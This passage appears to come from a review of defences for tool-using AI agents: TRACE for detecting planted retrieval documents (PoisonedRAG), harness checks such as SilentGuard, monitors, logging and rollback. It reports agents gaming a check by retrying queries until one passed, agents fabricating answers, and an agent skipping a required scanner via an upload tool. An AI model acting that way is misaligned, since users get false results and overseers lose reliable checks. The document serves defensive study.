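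TRACE, published in June 2026, works before the model answers and doesn't need a reported mistake. It looks for the answer the attacker wants the model to give. For each token in a document, it calculates how strongly a small change would affect the probability that the model writes a set phrase *y*, "Yes, the answer is:". If *x*ᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token *i*:

Influence(*x*ᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(*y* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)‖

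where the gradient ∇ is with respect to *x*ᵢ. Calculating it requires access to the model's internals, so an outside developer can't run TRACE on a model available only through an API.

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins adjacent tokens into phrases and keeps those that recur across documents. It then repeats the calculation with each of these phrases in place of *y*, and raises an alarm if influential words recur again.

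Chen and colleagues tested TRACE against PoisonedRAG, with five planted texts per question and five retrieved documents. Averaged over three models, one balanced setting detected 88.1% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13.2% of clean questions. It also identified at least part of the attacker's answer in 81.0% of attacks. Some other settings detected over 90% of attacks with nearly every model, and others kept false alarms to about 8%, but none did both. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, the balanced setting would produce about 150 false alarms for each attack it detected. The researchers therefore recommend TRACE as a first screen before a closer investigation.

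TRACE also can't distinguish documents coordinated to support a false answer from documents that agree because they are right. Its false-alarm rate rose to 39.2% on the 17 questions where voting works best, those with at least three genuine passages supporting the correct answer.

Once TRACE has found a suspicious phrase, an investigator can search the retrieved documents for it and check who added the ones that contain it. But in the balanced setting, TRACE flags a phrase only if it recurs in at least four of the five documents. The single planted notice about liver samples would not raise an alarm by itself, and it would also win the vote, because no other retrieved document gives a count. The institute's best chance of finding the notice may be to check the record of who added it.

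## What should happen when a check fails?

A check can show that 150 is the wrong count of human liver samples without showing that the right count is 60. The developer still has to decide what the harness does with the suspect number and what the agent may do next.

### Six responses

The harness can repeat the call, point the agent to another source, pass the number on with a warning, or withhold it. The agent can abstain by telling the user that it can't determine the value. Either can stop the task and call a person.

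| Response | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Timeouts, locked databases, one-off mix-ups between clients | A permanent fault returns the same number, and a repeated call may repeat a payment |
| Use another source | Permanent faults, denied access | The other source may share the fault or lack a safeguard |
| Warn the model | A failed check that is sometimes wrong, when the agent has another way to get the answer | The agent may report the number anyway |
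| Withhold the value | A failed check that is almost never wrong | The user may get no number |
| Abstain | Faults that leave no trustworthy source | The agent may give up when it could have found the answer |
| Call a person | Signs of tampering, or an action that nobody can undo | People are slow and may start to ignore frequent alarms |

Kaynar and colleagues gave similar guidance to a model that supervised their agents. The guidance recommends one or two retries after a timeout and none after a denial of access. A malformed or partial result gets one retry, after which the agent should treat the data as unavailable.

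Retries are safer if the harness repeats only suspicious calls. Dip and colleagues tested this on the ToolMaze benchmark. Repeating only the calls that failed a check duplicated a booking, payment or message 0.24 times per run, about a tenth as often as sending every call twice. But agents completed only 47.6% of the tasks in which just the first call was faulty, compared with 60.4% when every call was sent twice, presumably because the checks missed some faults that a second call would have cleared.

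Switching to another source can remove a protection. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a report and verify an authorisation before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent may go straight to an upload tool and successfully upload the report unscanned. Similarly, an agent that switches from a catalogue with signed answers to one without them loses the protection of the signatures.

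To abstain properly under the rules in *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent whose sources disagree must both tell the user and refrain from the disputed action. Picking one source without mentioning the conflict doesn't count.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) puts low-overhead local repairs first, such as retries and substitute tools, and reserves human help for failures that these repairs can't fix. That order assumes that the agent's other information is still trustworthy. If a router has changed one count, it may have changed others, so the institute should stop using the router before the agent tries anything else.

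### Warning, permission and withholding

Dip and colleagues compared several responses on their test catalogue, where every fault was permanent. Their own harness, SilentGuard, works like this:

1. It tests each count with extra queries, using the count invariant.
2. If the count fails, it sends the same call once more.
3. If the new count also fails, it removes the number from the response and tells the agent not to guess.
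4. It accepts an answer only if the count comes from a query that passed the test. It rejects any other count twice, then answers that the count cannot be determined.

The table shows the averages for seven open-weight models.

| After a failed check | Wrong answers with faults | Range across models | Correct answers with faults | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 74.0% | 32–87% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
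| Warning | 70.1% | 19–87% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning, and the agent may abstain | 18.2% | 0–59% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| Harness withholds the number | 1.7% | 0–3.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

On average, most of the improvement came from permission to abstain. Without evidence of a fault, a prompt that urged caution and allowed the model to abstain barely helped. Even with evidence, the effect of permission depended heavily on the model. Withholding the number made the choice of model matter much less.

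Hiding the failed number from the agent also mattered. In another version, the harness accepted only checked counts but left the failed one visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong (range 0.5% to 24.8%). In about half of those cases, the agent had kept sending different queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers in 70.2% of runs without a check and in 0.5% when the harness withheld the number after a failed check. Their accuracy in runs without faults rose from 92.1% to 98.1%. A warning with permission to abstain was enough for GPT-5.6 Sol (2.3% wrong), but Terra and Luna still gave wrong answers in 35.9% and 45.1% of runs. The warning also lowered the three models' average accuracy in runs without faults to 78.7%, although a correctly working catalogue should never set off the check. These runs took place on a company's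 internal platform, and its policy prevents the researchers from releasing the logs.

### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by having agents decline to answer. In runs with faults, agents using it responded 95.8% of the time that the count could not be determined. Dip and colleagues combined their results with and without faults to estimate that, if a quarter of runs are faulty, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong.

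In 100 tasks, that means about 65 right answers and 2 wrong ones with SilentGuard, compared with 68 right and 22 wrong without it. The harness's extra queries roughly double the time per faulty run, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds.

The trade-off is less favourable for faults that the check can't detect. On the six fault types that the researchers wrote afterwards, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. That test ran the harness without a model. Of the 94 counts it released, 53 (56%) were wrong, so a user could not have relied on a count just because it was released.

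Whether withholding pays depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Dip and colleagues give each method a score:

score = correct answers − λ × wrong answers

where λ is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one. For counts with the original faults, withholding scores higher than no check when λ exceeds 0.2. When agents had to list the matching records and met new fault types, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5% and correct ones from 56.7% to 7.1%. The threshold was then (56.7 − 7.1) / (37.8 − 11.5) ≈ 1.9, so a wrong list had to do almost twice as much harm as a correct one did good.

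The harness could instead repair the number. With the original faults, an automatic repair that recounted the records by other routes produced 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones. With the new faults, it returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. Dip and colleagues therefore recommend repair only for faults where a check can confirm the result.

### Two cases where advice helped

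Outcome Monitors, a system by Panthi and Abdelfattah, learns rules from correct results. When a result breaks a rule, the harness still passes the result to the agent but adds a note that names the broken rule and lists tools that could redo the step. The agent can ignore the note. On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, four models completed 10.9% of runs without the notes and 28.1% with them. Zhu and colleagues' prompt for the benchmark already told agents to check results and to stop if no route was left, so the notes helped beyond that general advice.

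Kaynar and colleagues used a stronger model as a monitor. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent advice. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main values appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals. The monitor then checks that the answer addresses the original question. If the answer fails, the agent can revise it.

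Fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But when the tool returned partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs, the monitor never acted, because it starts only after an error and a partial result doesn't produce one. A total computed from half the rows also passes the code checks, because it matches the rows the agent received.

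### Does an alternative route explain the difference?

In both studies, the agent usually had another way to get the answer. Every task by Kaynar and colleagues included one, and 91.5% of the notes from Outcome Monitors listed at least one tool besides the suspect one. A warned agent could therefore try the alternative instead of reporting the bad number. The agents in Dip and colleagues' catalogue could query only the faulty service.

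The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of tools from the note. Agents given the note without the list did no better than agents given no note, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. The 95% interval is wide, from 2.6 to 20.2 points, and the note in this experiment accompanied every tool result, not only suspect ones.

The tests on real APIs support the same conclusion. When SilentGuard rejected a misnamed filter, it returned a list of the parameters the service allowed. On five APIs, that list included the right filter, and agents answered 91% of questions correctly on average. On the other four, the filter belonged inside a search string that the agent's documentation didn't mention, and agents answered 42% correctly. The APIs differ in other ways too, so the missing filter may not explain the whole gap. Across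 all nine, 21.3% of answers were still wrong.

A way to recover from a failed check helps only if the agent finds it. The automatic repair showed that other queries to the faulty catalogue could often still return the right count. When Dip and colleagues added the names of recovery tools to their warning, wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%, but correct answers also fell, from 14.1% to 9.8%. The agents mainly became more likely to say that they didn't know.

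Something also has to trigger the advice. Outcome Monitors left 72.2% of answers wrong in the same catalogue, but its learned rules seldom detected a wrong count there, so that result is weak evidence about whether its advice would have worked.

Having another route available therefore probably explains much of the difference, provided that a check detects the fault and the agent learns where else to look. However, none of the studies removed only that route, and they measured different things. Panthi and Abdelfattah counted completed tasks, and that count can rise even if the remaining failures are just as misleading.

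### When most alarms are false

The judge that Dip and colleagues supplied with the results of the extra queries flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault and 13.9% of runs without one. How far to trust its alarms depends on how common faults are. If *f* is the share of runs with a fault, the share of alarms that are real is:

0.824*f* / [0.824*f* + 0.139(1 − *f*)]

The table compares this judge with Outcome Monitors' rules, which flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results on ToolMaze. The judge's rates are per run, while the rules' are per result.

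| Share that is faulty | Judge's alarms that are real | Learned rules' alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66% | 95% |
| 10% | 40% | 86% |
| 1% | 6% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% |

At a fault rate of 1%, a person who reviewed the judge's alarms would see about 17 false ones for each real one.

Blocking on a false alarm does less damage than expected from these figures, because the agent can ask again and get a count that the judge accepts. When the harness enforced the judge's verdicts, accuracy on runs without faults fell from 84.9% to 81.7%. In 10,000 runs with a 1% fault rate, enforcing the judge's verdicts would still lose about 330 correct answers and prevent 68 wrong ones. SilentGuard's exact check would lose about 14 correct answers and prevent 72 wrong ones.

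This is the case for blocking only on exact checks. SilentGuard withholds a value if the failed check has an estimated false-alarm rate of 1% or less, and otherwise adds a warning. None of the learned rules that failed on ToolMaze had held for more than 52 correct results, too few to qualify, so the harness only warned there. When the researchers withheld values on learned rules anyway, agents completed 32.1% of tasks, compared with 33.5% with warnings. That difference is small, so this experiment supports warning less strongly than the arithmetic does.

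Calling a check "exact" is also partly an assumption. The count invariant raised no false alarms on 25 live queries or on 49 correct answers from the tests on real APIs. Even if these were 74 independent trials, they would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4%. If the rate were 1% and one result in 100 were faulty, only about half of the alarms would be real. A developer should therefore measure how often a check fails on a service's normal traffic before letting the check block anything.

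Warnings have a cost too. On 114 pairs of fault-free runs, Panthi and Abdelfattah's agents completed 74 tasks with the notes and 74 without, but five tasks succeeded only with them and five only without. The 95% interval allows for a loss of up to 5.26 points on fault-free tasks, while the gain on faulty tasks could be as low as 11.25 points. In that unfavourable case, the notes help overall only if the share of faulty tasks exceeds:

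5.26 / (5.26 + 11.25) ≈ 32%

At the measured averages, they do no net harm at any fault rate.

An early monitor built by Kaynar and colleagues relied only on a model's judgement. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. As a compromise, the final version lets the agent revise its answer and resubmit it once, so the user can still get a correct answer after a mistaken veto.

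### What to log

Some bad results will get through, and the institute may discover them only after the agent has acted. Suppose it learns in November that a router changed counts throughout October. To find and reverse the consequences, it needs a log like this:

| What to log | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Each request, the raw reply and the time | Comparing the catalogue's 60 with the 20 in the agent's report |
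| The server, tool version and router | Finding every result that took the same route |
| The outcome of each check, and whether the harness released, flagged or withheld the result | Finding answers that relied on a doubtful number |
| The results and notes behind each answer, new note and action | Tracing what the false count affected |
| The agent's state before it read each result | Restarting from a point before the error |
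| How to reverse each action, or a statement that nobody can | Cancelling an unnecessary order for 40 samples |

The links between results and actions matter because deleting the false number doesn't remove the later work the agent based on it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts from a memory record already identified as false and follows the logged links to every claim, tool call and note that depended on it. The program keeps anything that has independent support and reruns only the steps that the answer needs.

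In 150 test cases, this produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% with the language model's repairs. The program also keeps a conclusion if a single unaffected source supports any part of it, so some errors can survive the repair.

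A saved state can matter even more than the links. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that chose which compounds to test for a heart-safety risk. Numerical faults in the predicted scores had changed 39 of its decisions. Replacing the prediction file after the agent had read it corrected none of them, apparently because the faulty values were still in the agent's history. Restoring the agent's state from before it read the file and supplying verified scores corrected all 39.

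Actions that affect systems outside the agent must be undone separately. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs each tool call before it runs and pairs it with a call that reverses its effect, such as a cancellation for an order. To undo a task, it runs the reversing calls from last to first. If it finds no reversing call for a tool, it treats the tool as having changed nothing, which could leave an order in place. *MemTX* (2026) instead records such an action as irreversible so that someone can deal with it. MemTX can't repair anything whose origin wasn't logged.

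The repair must also leave the evidence intact. *Mnemosyne* (2026) forbids a repair from deleting or hiding the record that triggered it, unless the repair has resolved the failure. The institute should likewise remove the agent's access to the note "20 in stock" but keep a copy, because investigators may need it to find other victims of the same router.

These methods are new. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any way to roll back changes, and none reported how well recovery worked after corruption.

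Some actions, such as using up the last of a tissue sample, can't be undone even if they are logged. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore classifies actions in advance by whether the system can reverse them, and requires explicit authorisation for those it can't.
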